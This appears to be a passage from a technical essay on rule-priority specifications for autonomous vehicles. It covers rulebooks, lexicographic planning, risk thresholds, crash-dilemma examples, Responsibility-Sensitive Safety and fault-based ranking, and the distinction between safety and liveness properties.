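The rulebook therefore eliminates $a$ and $d$, so the car may follow either $b$ or $c$. If an engineer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst becomes $b, c, d, a$, and the car squeezes past. If the engineer ranks clearance above lane keeping, the order becomes $c, d, b, a$, and the car crosses the line.

Censi and colleagues tested both priority orders in a research car's planning software, with the car overtaking a stationary vehicle. They scored clearance by how far the car fell short of the required distance. When lane keeping ranked first, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close. When clearance ranked first, it crossed the lane boundary and left enough room.

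They see the unranked pairs as an advantage because a specification should leave details open where they don't matter. But how close a car passes to an obstacle probably does matter. If the rulebook doesn't settle it, whoever programs the planner will decide, perhaps without noticing.

### Refining a rulebook

Engineers can start with a few widely accepted rules and add detail for each country or vehicle. Censi and colleagues define three operations for this:

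- Priority refinement ranks a pair of rules that the rulebook had left unranked.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that each operation preserves every strict preference, so a trajectory that was strictly better than another before the change remains so afterwards. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook, and manufacturers could use these operations to add to it without reversing any of the regulator's preferences. The theorem doesn't show that those preferences are sensible, and manufacturers would still decide any cases the regulator left open.

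Aggregation, which merges several rules into one, reintroduces weights into the rulebook. In another experiment, a car had to change lanes before an intersection while a stationary vehicle was in the way. Censi and colleagues merged a rule against changing lanes too near the intersection with a rule against turning away from the lane's direction, and the weight on the turning rule affected which path the car took.

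The merged score must also improve whenever one of the original scores improves and the other stays the same. Using the larger of the two scores fails this condition because the pairs (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.2) would both score 1, so the rulebook would no longer rank the second pair as better.

Augmentation changes very little, because a rule added at the bottom can separate only trajectories that tie on all the existing rules. Such ties will be rare if the rulebook already includes a score such as path length. An engineer who notices that a rule against scaring farm animals is missing would probably want the new rule to outrank path length. The theorem does not cover inserting a rule in the middle, which can reverse earlier preferences, so the engineer would have to check the car's behaviour again.

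Censi and colleagues reported in 2019 that nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, used rulebooks with about 15 rules in its production software for a limited operating area. They estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare cases such as farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. Ranking the groups would be much easier than ranking individual rules, because 12 groups form only 66 pairs while 200 rules form 19,900. Engineers would still need weights or further rankings within each group.

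### Minimum-violation planning

Minimum-violation planning searches for a trajectory that breaks the requirements as little as possible. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues give a robot several missions, such as visiting a region and then returning to base, that it may not be able to complete together. Each mission has a reward, and their algorithm finds the plan with the highest total.

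When a robot maximises a weighted sum of mission rewards, several minor missions can outweigh a major one. With rewards of 4, 3 and 2, the robot would give up the first mission to complete the other two. Rewards of 4, 2 and 1 prevent this, because the two smaller rewards add up to only 3. This choice of rewards gives strict priority only because each mission is either complete or not.

When rules give graded scores, a planner can compare lists of those scores in strict priority order. Censi and colleagues describe developers ranking all the rules against one another, then using a planner that searches a network of possible path segments for the best trajectory. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, notes that engineers can always complete a rulebook's ranking without contradicting it, and that the best choice under the complete ranking is also optimal under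 the original.

Xiao and colleagues use a version called TORQ, for "total order over equivalence classes", in which any two rules either have equal rank or one outranks the other. Rules of equal rank form a class. To compare two trajectories, an engineer finds the highest-ranked class that each one violates. The trajectory with the lower-ranked class is better. If the class is the same for both, the engineer compares each trajectory's largest score in that class, and moves down to the next class if they tie.

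In their example, clearance from parked vehicles ranks highest, lane keeping and the speed limit share the next class, and comfort ranks lowest. Trajectory $a$ ranks below $b$ and $c$ because only $a$ passes too close to a parked vehicle. Trajectory $b$ ranks above $c$ because its largest score in the middle class is lower (0.1 versus 0.4). This comparison puts lane keeping and speeding on a common scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of scale again acts as a weight.

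To plan a trajectory, the software first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest-priority class and tries again. If that fails, it tries relaxing the second-lowest class alone, then the two lowest together, before relaxing the third-lowest. With $N$ classes there are $2^N$ combinations, so three classes give 8 and a dozen give 4,096.

When the software relaxes several classes together, it minimises a weighted sum of their squared violations, with larger weights for higher classes. Within that group, a large enough gain on a lower rule can therefore outweigh a small loss on a higher one. The method follows the priority order strictly when choosing which classes to relax, but not when determining how much to violate each one.

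A trajectory satisfies a TORQ if no better one was possible from the same starting point. A drive that ends in a collision can therefore pass if every alternative was worse. The test is also strict, because a drive fails if even a slightly better alternative existed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail too many drives and suggest a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

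### Approximating strict priority

Most optimisation software minimises a single number, which makes strict priority hard to enforce. Suppose the top rule has a weight of 1,000 and the lower rule a weight of 1. An improvement of 0.0005 on the top rule is then worth only 0.5, so a loss of 1 on the lower rule outweighs it. With a larger weight, a small enough improvement on the top rule can still be outweighed. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, point out that no formula can turn two continuously varying scores into one number that always respects strict priority. Each possible top score would need its own interval of numbers to hold the lower scores, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible top scores than fractions.

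Rounding the scores removes this obstacle. Halder and colleagues discretise the ranked problem and combine the scores by bit-shifting. For example, if both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 15, the software can multiply the top score by 16, which shifts it four places to the left in binary, and add the lower one. One point on the top rule then adds 16, more than the lower rule's maximum of 15.

Another approach is to solve for one rule at a time. The software minimises violation of the top rule, then minimises violation of the second without making the first worse, and so on. In principle this enforces strict priority exactly, but optimisers often stop at a solution that is only better than its close neighbours. Because the early steps leave out the lower rules, they can settle on a poor solution that later steps cannot correct.

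Penlington and colleagues instead put all the rules in a weighted sum from the start and gradually shrink the weights on the lower-priority ones. In a toy problem with two rules and 10,000 random starting points, the fastest shrinking schedule reached the best solution from 2.5 per cent of the starting points, and the slowest reached it from all of them.

They also compared solving rule by rule with using shrinking weights in simulated driving. In 150 ordinary traffic scenarios, the methods tied in 117. In a harder scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the car and braked for a traffic jam, while the lane to the left was free. Reaching the destination on time outranked keeping to the lane, so the car should have moved left. Solving rule by rule left it behind the other vehicle in all 15 variants. With shrinking weights, it changed lanes in 14 variants and did better under the ranking in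 13. In the remaining two, it briefly broke the speed limit in one and ended up on the shoulder in the other.

The count of 13 out of 15 leaves out differences below 0.001 on any rule. Over the 15 variants, the average score on the collision rule was 0.0038 with shrinking weights and 0.000056 when solving rule by rule. Since collisions rank first, applying strict priority to the averages would instead favour the older method.

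Some controller designers deliberately give up strict priority. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort nine types of driving rule into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. They penalise the square of each tier's violation, with much larger weights for higher tiers. They call this a priority bias because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

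Squaring the penalty makes it very small for small violations. Suppose the safety weight is 1,000 and the car gains 1 point of efficiency for each metre by which it breaks a safety margin. With a linear penalty, the car loses 1,000 points and gains 1 for each metre, so it keeps to the margin. With a squared penalty, a shortfall of $s$ metres loses $1000s^2$ points and gains $s$, and the best value of $s$ is 0.0005 m. Half a millimetre is harmless, but a smaller weight or a larger gain would increase the shortfall. Hajieghrary and colleagues accept this because the squared penalty made their solver more reliable.

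They tested the controller in 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points lower than when the car replayed the human driver's trajectory. But compliance was 2.1 points lower for the rule about staying on the drivable surface and 2.3 points lower for the speed limit, mostly in scenarios where the car departed furthest from the human's path. The median computation took 28 ms and the longest took 104 ms, slightly more than the 100 ms between plans.

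This controller doesn't rank hitting a vehicle against leaving the road. Both belong to the safety tier, which has one shared penalty based on the larger violation. In the published formulas, the collision violation is in square metres and the road-edge violation is in metres, so the choice of units can partly determine which requirement the controller violates.

### Tiny gains and small risks

Strict priority has consequences that many owners would reject. Suppose clearance outranks punctuality, and the delivery robot can either come 10 cm too close and arrive on time, or come 9.9 cm too close and arrive an hour late. Under strict priority, the robot must choose the second option to gain one millimetre of clearance, however long the delay.

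Small risks cause the same problem. If the top rule minimises the probability of a collision, a car must choose a probability of 1.0 in a billion over 1.1 in a billion, even if that means never setting off. The lower rules would matter only when two options had exactly the same collision probability, which would almost never happen on the road.

An obvious remedy is to ignore small differences on the top rule. Suppose the robot treats two options as tied if their top-rule scores differ by less than 1, and then compares them on the lower rule:

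| Option | Top-rule score | Lower-rule score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 1.2 | 1 |

A and B differ by 0.6 on the top rule, which is small enough to ignore, so the lower rule decides and B wins. B and C also differ by 0.6, so the lower rule decides again and C wins. But A and C differ by 1.2, which is too much to ignore, so the top rule decides and A wins. Each option loses to one of the others, so there is no best option.

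A planner that keeps the winner of each comparison would choose C if it considered the options in the order A, B, C. It would choose A in the order B, C, A, and B in the order C, A, B. A car that replans several times a second could keep switching between plans, with each switch looking like an improvement. Without A to compare against, the car could also move from B to C and then to plans with still worse scores on the top rule, each worse than the last by 0.6.

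Penlington and colleagues' tolerance of 0.001 cannot cause a cycle in their results, because they compared only two methods in each variant and a cycle needs at least three options. A planner that used the same test to choose among many trajectories could produce a cycle.

### Thresholds and scores that reach zero

A fixed threshold prevents cycles because each option has a single score, whichever option it is compared with. The engineer measures how far each option exceeds an acceptable level, rather than comparing the difference between two options with the tolerance. With a threshold of 1, the top-rule scores of A, B and C become 0, 0 and 0.2, so C comes last. A and B tie, and B wins on the lower rule.

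Rounding has the same advantage, but the result depends on where the cutoffs fall. If the software rounds to the nearest whole number, the top-rule scores become 0, 1 and 1, and A wins. If it rounds down, they become 0, 0 and 1, and B wins.

An engineer could also keep every option whose top-rule score is within 1 of the best, then use the lower rule to choose among them. This keeps A and B and selects B. But if A becomes unavailable, B's 0.6 becomes the best top-rule score, C comes within the tolerance, and the robot switches to C. Its choice has changed because it lost an option it wasn't going to take, which would be hard to explain after an accident.

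Violation scores act as a kind of threshold, because they are zero whenever the robot meets the requirement. If clearance of 2 m is enough, a robot that keeps 2.1 m away ties with one that keeps 5 m away, and the choice between them can depend on punctuality. Such ties are common in ordinary driving. In most of Penlington and colleagues' 150 ordinary scenarios, both methods satisfied all five rules to within 0.001, although the recorded car had met the top three rules in all of these scenarios. A top rule that rewards every additional metre of clearance never produces these ties, so it should not rank above anything the owner cares about.

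Scores that reach zero don't solve the problem of small risks, because any possible violation has an expected score above zero. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore gives each rule a measure of risk and an acceptable threshold, and proves that the resulting comparisons are consistent. One rule might use the average violation and another the worst possible one.

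Wongpiromsarn applies this approach to a car merging onto a motorway. Avoiding collisions ranks first, followed by not forcing the vehicle behind to brake, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. Wongpiromsarn measures risk for the first three using conditional value at risk, the average violation in the worst fraction of cases. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 merges and looks at the worst 10. If two fall 0.5 m short of the required clearance and the other eight meet it, the risk is 0.1 m. The average over all 1,000 merges would be only 0.001 m, which would make the two dangerous ones easy to miss.

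The software works down the ranking. At each level, it keeps every remaining plan that meets the threshold. If none does, it keeps the plans that exceed the threshold by the least. The thresholds therefore work like caps, but the software can still select a plan when none meets them.

The search can stop at any time and return a plan, with a bound on how far that plan is from the best one. The bound is valid only if the engineer knows how quickly the risk can change as the plan changes, and this may be hard to establish for simulated traffic.

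Above a threshold, even tiny gains still override the other rules. If every plan exceeds the acceptable collision risk, the car must take the one with the lowest risk, however small its advantage and however badly it does on the other rules. Most people may want that in an emergency, but it is less reasonable if a cautious engineer has set the threshold so low that the car exceeds it every day.

A threshold for each manoeuvre also does little to limit the total risk. If a car may accept a one-in-a-million chance of a collision at every merge, and a fleet makes a million merges a day, the rule allows about one collision a day.

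Engineers can also limit strict priority to the pairs of rules where no trade-off is acceptable. Wongpiromsarn's merging example ranks the four levels strictly, but uses a weighted sum of harsh acceleration and sharp steering within the comfort level. A delivery robot's owner could similarly set a minimum distance from people and rank it first, then use a weighted sum for late and undelivered parcels. The robot would then never go closer to people than the minimum to save time if a route that kept the distance was available.

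## Leaving the road to avoid hitting a vehicle

A car is travelling at 20 m/s on a two-lane country road when a stopped vehicle blocks its lane. Another car is approaching in the opposite lane, and a grass verge runs beside the road. By the time the software is ready to act, the stopped vehicle is 20 m away. The car needs 25 m to stop at 8 m/s², so if it only brakes, it will hit the vehicle at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 20} = \sqrt{80} \approx 8.9 \text{ m/s},$$

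or about 32 km/h.

At 20 m/s, steering around the vehicle takes less distance than stopping. Suppose the tyres can accelerate the car at 8 m/s² in any direction. If the car steers towards the verge as hard as it can for half a second, then back equally hard for another half second, it moves 2 m sideways, just enough to clear a vehicle 1.8 m wide, and ends up parallel to the road. It travels about 20 m in that second. Steering this hard leaves no grip for braking, so the car is still doing 20 m/s when it passes the vehicle.

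### Ranking the three options

An engineer could specify this case with four rules from the ScenicRules benchmark. In order of priority, the car must not hit people outside vehicles, must not hit vehicles, must stay within the drivable area, and must stay on the correct side of the road. Chang and colleagues also rank rules that directly affect people's safety above rules about road layout, though they offer their order only as a baseline.

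Their score for hitting a vehicle is the total kinetic energy the vehicles lose. Suppose the car has 60 kJ when it hits a stationary vehicle, each weighs 1,500 kg, and they move off together. The pair has 30 kJ after the impact, so the score is the 30 kJ that went into crushing metal. A head-on crash that stops two such cars, each travelling at 20 m/s, scores 600 kJ. If the car was in the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane, the swerve puts 1.15 m of its width onto the verge. The car is 4.5 m long, so 5.2 m² of it is outside the drivable area.

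| Option | People | Vehicles | Drivable area | Correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0 | 30 kJ | 0 | 0 |
| Steer onto the verge | 0 | 0 | 5.2 m² | 0 |
| Steer into the opposite lane | 0 | 600 kJ | 0 | above 0 |

All three options do equally well at avoiding people, but only driving onto the verge avoids hitting a vehicle, so the car leaves the road. If staying on the drivable area ranked above avoiding vehicles, the car would brake in its lane and hit the stopped vehicle. If the opposite lane were empty, the car would use that lane instead of the verge, because doing so would break only the lowest-ranked of the four rules.

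Chang and colleagues describe two simulated runs of a scenario in which a car drove straight through an intersection while an oncoming vehicle turned across its path. In the first run, the car hit the vehicle. In the second, it swerved and avoided the vehicle, but left the drivable area and crossed to the wrong side of the road. The four-rule order ranks the second run higher.

Strict priority gives a much less sensible result if the stopped vehicle is 24.9 m away. Braking alone then leads to an impact at 1.3 m/s, about walking pace. The car would still swerve onto the grass at 20 m/s, because any collision with a vehicle outranks any departure from the road. A collision score that stays at zero for impacts below, say, 2 m/s would prevent this.

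### A pedestrian or a ditch beside the road

If the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on grass, it needs 50 m of clear verge to stop after passing the vehicle. It may be able to steer back onto the road sooner, but its engineers should not count on that on a slippery surface.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the verge 40 m beyond the stopped vehicle. If the car leaves the road, it cannot steer back in time and will hit the pedestrian at 8.9 m/s, the same speed at which it would have hit the vehicle. The pedestrian lacks the protection that seat belts and a metal body give the people in the vehicle. The rule about people ranks first, so the car brakes in its lane.

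That seems right here, but the order would also rank even the most violent crash between vehicles as better than the lightest contact with a pedestrian. The rule about people covers only those outside vehicles, and passengers count only through the energy of the vehicle collision. To compare injuries inside and outside vehicles, an engineer needs a single score for both.

A larger gap in the four rules is that none of them covers harm to passengers. If the car rolls over in a ditch, its passengers may be badly hurt, but it has hit no pedestrian or vehicle. Its only violation is leaving the drivable area, so under the ranking it should choose the ditch over hitting a vehicle. The specification needs a rule about harm to passengers, ranked near the top.

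Steering into the ditch also raises the question of how much risk a car may impose on its passengers to protect others. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, describes cars that must decide whether to accept a small risk to their passengers to spare other road users an equal or greater one. If a rollover does ten times as much harm as the rear-end crash, entering the ditch does less harm on average only when the chance of rolling over is below one in ten. This calculation counts everyone's injuries equally, which a buyer of the car may disagree with.

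National crash statistics are a poor guide to these harms. In the United States, crashes in which a vehicle runs off the road kill many more people than rear-end crashes, although rear-end crashes are much more common. But many drivers who run off the road are asleep, drunk or going too fast for a bend, and many rear-end crashes happen in slow queues. The comparison doesn't show whether a controlled swerve onto a known verge is worse than hitting a vehicle at 32 km/h. To find out, engineers would need to compare crashes at similar speeds and with similar roadsides.

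### A vehicle that may not be there

Sensors sometimes report obstacles that don't exist. Suppose the software gives a probability $p$ that the stopped vehicle is real. The expected collision score is then $30p$ kJ if the car brakes in its lane and zero if it leaves the road. Under strict priority the car therefore leaves the road whenever $p$ is above zero, even if $p$ is one in a million.

Comparing expected harm gives a different answer. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, proposes a simple formula for this, in which the car considers every possible outcome $x$ of a manoeuvre $X$, multiplies its severity $s(x)$ by its probability, and adds up the results:

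$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X).$$

Let $C$ be the harm if the car brakes and hits a real vehicle, and $b$ the expected harm of braking hard for nothing, mainly because the driver behind may run into the car. Let $r$ be the expected harm of leaving the road, which is the same whether or not the vehicle exists. Braking then has an expected harm of $pC + (1-p)b$, and leaving the road has $r$. If $C$ is greater than $b$, leaving the road does less harm when

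$$p > \frac{r - b}{C - b}.$$

With invented values of $C = 10$ and $b = 0.5$, the threshold depends on the roadside as follows:

| Beside the road | $r$ | Leave the road if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, empty verge | 1 | 0.05 |
| Rough verge | 3 | 0.26 |
| Ditch with an 8 per cent chance of a rollover of severity 100 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Anything at least as harmful as the collision | 10 or more | never |

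Braking needs much less certainty than leaving the road. If the car carries on at 20 m/s and the vehicle is real, the impact has five times the energy of an impact after braking. If its harm is also five times as great, or 50, braking is better than carrying on once $p$ exceeds about 0.012. Beside the rough verge, the car should therefore carry on when $p$ is below about 1 per cent, brake in its lane when $p$ is between 1 and 26 per cent, and leave the road when $p$ is higher.

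Adding a risk threshold to the collision rule would stop the car from swerving at every false detection, but the threshold stays the same whatever is beside the road. With a threshold of 0.26, a car that is 50 per cent sure the vehicle is there would drive into the ditch, even though braking would do less expected harm. A car that is 10 per cent sure would stay in its lane beside a smooth verge, even though leaving the road would do less expected harm. The engineer could vary the threshold with the roadside, but would then need the same estimates of harm that strict priority was supposed to avoid.

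The expected-harm method also depends on $p$ being accurate. About three in ten of the detections that the software assigns a probability of 0.3 should be real. Engineers can check this for common obstacles, but they may have few examples of a stopped vehicle at this distance and speed.

The car can't wait long for better evidence either. It will reach the vehicle in 1 second, and to avoid contact it must move at least 1.8 m sideways, which takes 0.95 seconds at full grip. That leaves about 50 ms, which is enough time for the fast detector in the earlier braking example to process one more image, but not for the slow one.

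### An experiment with an unavoidable collision

If there is a wall instead of a verge, the car can only choose which vehicle to hit. Censi and colleagues tested such a case with the planning software of their research car, a Renault Zoe. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and the team limited its braking to 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop.

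The score for each collision was the car's expected speed along the road at impact. When the software treated all collisions alike, it planned to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane. The swerve gave the car more distance to brake, which made the impact slower. By simple arithmetic, a car that stays in its lane hits the approaching vehicle at about 4.1 m/s, and an extra metre of braking distance would reduce this to about 3.4 m/s.

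The team then split the collision rule in two and made it more important to avoid collisions that would be the car's fault than collisions caused by someone else. The software now planned to stay in its lane, where the other vehicle was driving against the direction of traffic. A collision there would be the other driver's fault, whereas the car would be at fault if it swerved into the opposite lane.

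In this example, avoiding fault raises the impact speed only slightly. But fault ranks strictly above impact speed, so the software would also choose a faultless crash at 15 m/s over an at-fault crash at 1 m/s. The experiment shows that the priority order controls the plan, as intended. It can't show that fault is a good criterion, because it covers only one simulated situation and doesn't measure injury.

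### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Censi and colleagues say their fault-based ranking fully expresses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the fact that no car can rule out every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent other cars from hitting it, and could avoid that risk only by staying parked. RSS instead aims for a car that never causes an accident and that compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

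The model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for five rules. A car must not run into the vehicle in front or cut in recklessly. It must not force its way through, even when it has the right of way, and it must take care where it can't see far. It must also avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe following distance. They assume that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as the model allows, while the car behind accelerates during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes:

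$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the rear vehicle's greatest acceleration, $a_{\text{rear}}$ is the least braking required of it, and $a_{\text{front}}$ is the hardest braking by the front vehicle that it must allow for. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero. With a response time of 0.25 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s must stay 31.3 m from a stationary vehicle. If the vehicle in front is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², 11.3 m is enough.

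The 20 m gap in the road-departure example is well below 31.3 m, but whether the car was at fault depends on how the gap arose. If the other vehicle pulled out of a side road and stopped, its driver created the danger. If it had been standing round a bend, the car was going too fast for the distance it could see. If it had been in plain view for 100 m, the car should have braked much earlier. The positions and speeds at the last moment are the same in all three cases, so software that ranks collisions by fault must also track what happened before.

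Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur on a multi-lane road if every car responds as RSS requires. When another driver fails to do so, RSS requires the car to take evasive action if it can do this without breaking its duties to anyone else. Swerving into the path of the oncoming car would break such a duty. Swerving onto the empty verge would not, because no other road user is there, but the manoeuvre must also stay within a limit on sideways acceleration. If regulators set that limit below what the swerve needs, RSS doesn't require the car to swerve.

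The test for an evasive manoeuvre doesn't cover ditches or the edge of the road. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) notes that RSS doesn't specifically address cases where obeying the traffic code conflicts with avoiding harm to people. RSS also doesn't rank collisions by severity when every manoeuvre leads to one. The ranking in the rulebook experiment goes further than RSS because it also determines which vehicle the car hits.

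### Arguments about fault

The best argument for using fault is that it protects people who have nothing to do with the danger. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the engineer Chris Gerdes argues that if a bicycle suddenly enters a car's lane, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, short of swerving into someone who was obeying the law. Drivers who follow the rules expect to travel safely, and a car that hits one of them to spare somebody else violates that expectation.

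Gerdes also doubts that a car can predict injuries well enough to choose the least harmful crash. Even if it could, that choice might punish people for protecting themselves. D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a car that steers towards a cyclist wearing a helmet because that cyclist is more likely to survive.

D'Amato, Gerdes and colleagues rank three rules for a car, in order of priority: maintain its duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code. In the road-departure example, avoiding harm outranks the traffic code, so the car leaves the road if the verge is empty. If a pedestrian is on the verge, the duty of care to that person comes first, so the car brakes in its lane. The car doesn't have to decide whether the pedestrian or the people in the stopped vehicle would suffer more.

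There is some evidence that ordinary people also take fault into account. Chang and colleagues examined a scenario in which several pedestrians came close to a car. Their default rulebook ranked evasive moves such as a lane change higher, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. The team attributes this to the pedestrians having caused the lack of clearance. This was one scenario about keeping a distance, and people may judge differently when a collision is at stake.

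The main objection is that the person at fault may be the one who would suffer the most harm. A child who runs into the road has caused the danger, but most people would want a car to scrape a lawfully driven vehicle at low speed if that saved the child's life. Under a strict ban on involving third parties, the car would brake as hard as possible and still hit the child. Gerdes's doubts about predicting injuries matter less here, because a rough estimate is enough to show that hitting a child at speed is far worse than scraping a door.

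Sometimes nobody is at fault. The stopped vehicle may have broken down a moment earlier, in which case its passengers are as innocent as the people in the opposite lane. The car may also be at fault because its software recognised the vehicle too late, and it may be unable to detect this error at the time. A manufacturer also has a financial interest in a rule that reduces its liability, whether or not the rule reduces injuries.

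Using fault to limit what a car may do to bystanders seems more defensible than using it to rank all crashes. A specification could forbid manoeuvres that put an uninvolved person at serious risk, then minimise expected harm among the remaining manoeuvres. Someone would still have to define "serious", but the car would no longer choose a violent crash over a scratched door merely because another driver would be at fault for the violent crash.

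### Two swerves on film

Chang and colleagues open their paper with two videos of cars whose requirements conflicted. In the first, a scooter rider in a bike lane falls into the road in front of a driverless Waymo car, which swerves into the lane to its left and nearly crosses into oncoming traffic. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* reports that the car missed the rider and that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, shared the video as an example of the car's safety benefits. The manoeuvre fits the four-rule order, in which avoiding a person ranks first. But companies choose which videos to share, so one success doesn't show how often such swerves go wrong.

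In the second video, a Tesla enters the oncoming lane to go round a large puddle. Chang and colleagues interpret this as putting passenger comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. Their baseline ranks comfort last, so under strict priority ordering the car should have driven through the puddle. The puddle might have hidden a pothole or reduced the car's grip, so safety may also have been a reason to avoid it.

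Many human drivers would go round a puddle if the other lane were clear, which suggests a problem with the benchmark's rule against driving on the wrong side. Its score adds up the area of the car that is over the line at each moment, whether the oncoming lane is empty or busy. If the score were zero when no vehicle was near, the rule would allow the detour without ranking comfort above safety.

Neither video shows that the car's software contained a priority order. According to *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla trains one neural network to turn sensor data into steering and braking, and the network learns value judgements from human driving. Tesla vice-president Ashok Elluswamy calls choices like the one involving the puddle "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead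 of five. Engineers can't look up which rule takes priority in such a network, though they can test what it does in thousands of situations.

### Whether crash dilemmas are worth specifying

Goodall argues that some crash decisions have a moral component that engineers can't avoid. Even an automated car with perfect sensors will sometimes crash. For example, a distracted truck driver might approach from behind while the car is waiting at a traffic light with vehicles on every side. A human driver reacts in the moment, but an automated car follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier. If the car can't avoid injuring someone, that programmer has helped to decide who gets hurt.

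He illustrates this with a bus that veers into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its passengers. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which probably leads to a severe crash but avoids one if the bus returns to its lane.

Suppose a severe crash scores 10 for severity and a moderate one scores 4. Squeezing past is better than the head-on crash only if the bus has more than a 60 per cent chance of returning to its lane. Choosing these scores involves moral judgement. Goodall asks whether it matters how many passengers the bus is carrying, and whether they are adults or children. He sees no obvious way to write human morality into software, because any fixed set of rules leaves gaps and a machine follows rules literally. For example, a car that must never allow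 a person to come to harm might not brake suddenly, because sudden braking can cause whiplash.

One objection is that such cases are too rare to matter. D'Amato and colleagues say that dilemmas with unavoidable collisions are uncommon in practice. They also cite the legal scholar Henry Prakken, who questions whether developers need to consider ethical dilemmas at all. He argues that traffic law already embodies the values of safety and efficiency, and that other parts of the law resolve many apparent conflicts.

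A more practical objection is that the car should have been going more slowly. At 17.9 m/s, only 2.1 m/s (about 8 km/h) slower, it could have stopped within 20 m and avoided the dilemma. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes treats keeping a lookout and controlling speed as part of the duty of care.

Lower speed also makes the remaining crashes less severe. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) when a student crossed quickly between stopped vehicles. The car braked but still hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. If the car had been travelling at 20 m/s, it could easily have killed her.

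Slower driving would probably prevent more injuries than any ranking of crashes, so a separate rule should require the car to be able to stop within the distance it can see is clear. But this rule doesn't cover a vehicle that pulls out 10 m ahead, and it can't help the car at the traffic light, which is already stopped.

Manufacturers still need to specify what the car should do in these situations, even though they are rare. As Gerdes points out in the Stanford HAI interview, a car will do something when a collision is unavoidable, whether its makers designed that behaviour or it emerged from other rules. If they haven't examined the case, they may learn only after a crash that their software drives into ditches to avoid falsely detected vehicles.

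The same priorities affect ordinary driving. Lin, in *Here's How Tesla Solves A Self-Driving Crash Dilemma*, argues that we can learn something about normal cases from a carmaker's approach to crash dilemmas. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, proposes that cars put safety first but may, within limits, depart from strict compliance with the law when compliance would undermine other important values. A car may make this kind of choice many times a day, for example when it crosses a line to give a cyclist more room.

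## When stopping is and is not acceptable

A delivery robot that never leaves its charger breaks no safety rule, but it delivers nothing. Computer scientists therefore distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In temporal logic, using the "always" and "eventually" operators $G$ and $F$, the delivery robot might have one of each:

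$$G\,\neg collision \qquad \text{and} \qquad G(request \rightarrow F\,delivered).$$

Safety and liveness properties differ in how a run can break them. A robot breaks a safety property at a definite moment, and nothing it does afterwards can repair the run. No finite recording can show a tester that a robot has broken a liveness property, because a robot that has sat on its charger for a week might still deliver the parcel tomorrow. Adding a deadline solves this, since a robot that must deliver within ten minutes has failed if it hasn't delivered by then. The deadline technically turns the requirement into a safety property, but an idle robot still violates it.

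"Safety" is a technical term here for a requirement that something never happens, whether or not that thing is dangerous. "Never give a parcel to the wrong person" is therefore a safety property even if the parcel contains a leaflet. "Eventually let a trapped passenger out" concerns danger, but it is a liveness property because it requires something to happen eventually.

A specification needs safety properties to keep a robot from running people over on the way to its destination, and liveness properties or deadlines to keep it from stopping for good at the first difficulty. Engineers often make stopping the fallback because a stationary robot can't drive into anything, but people may still run into it or need to get past.

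### The minimal risk condition

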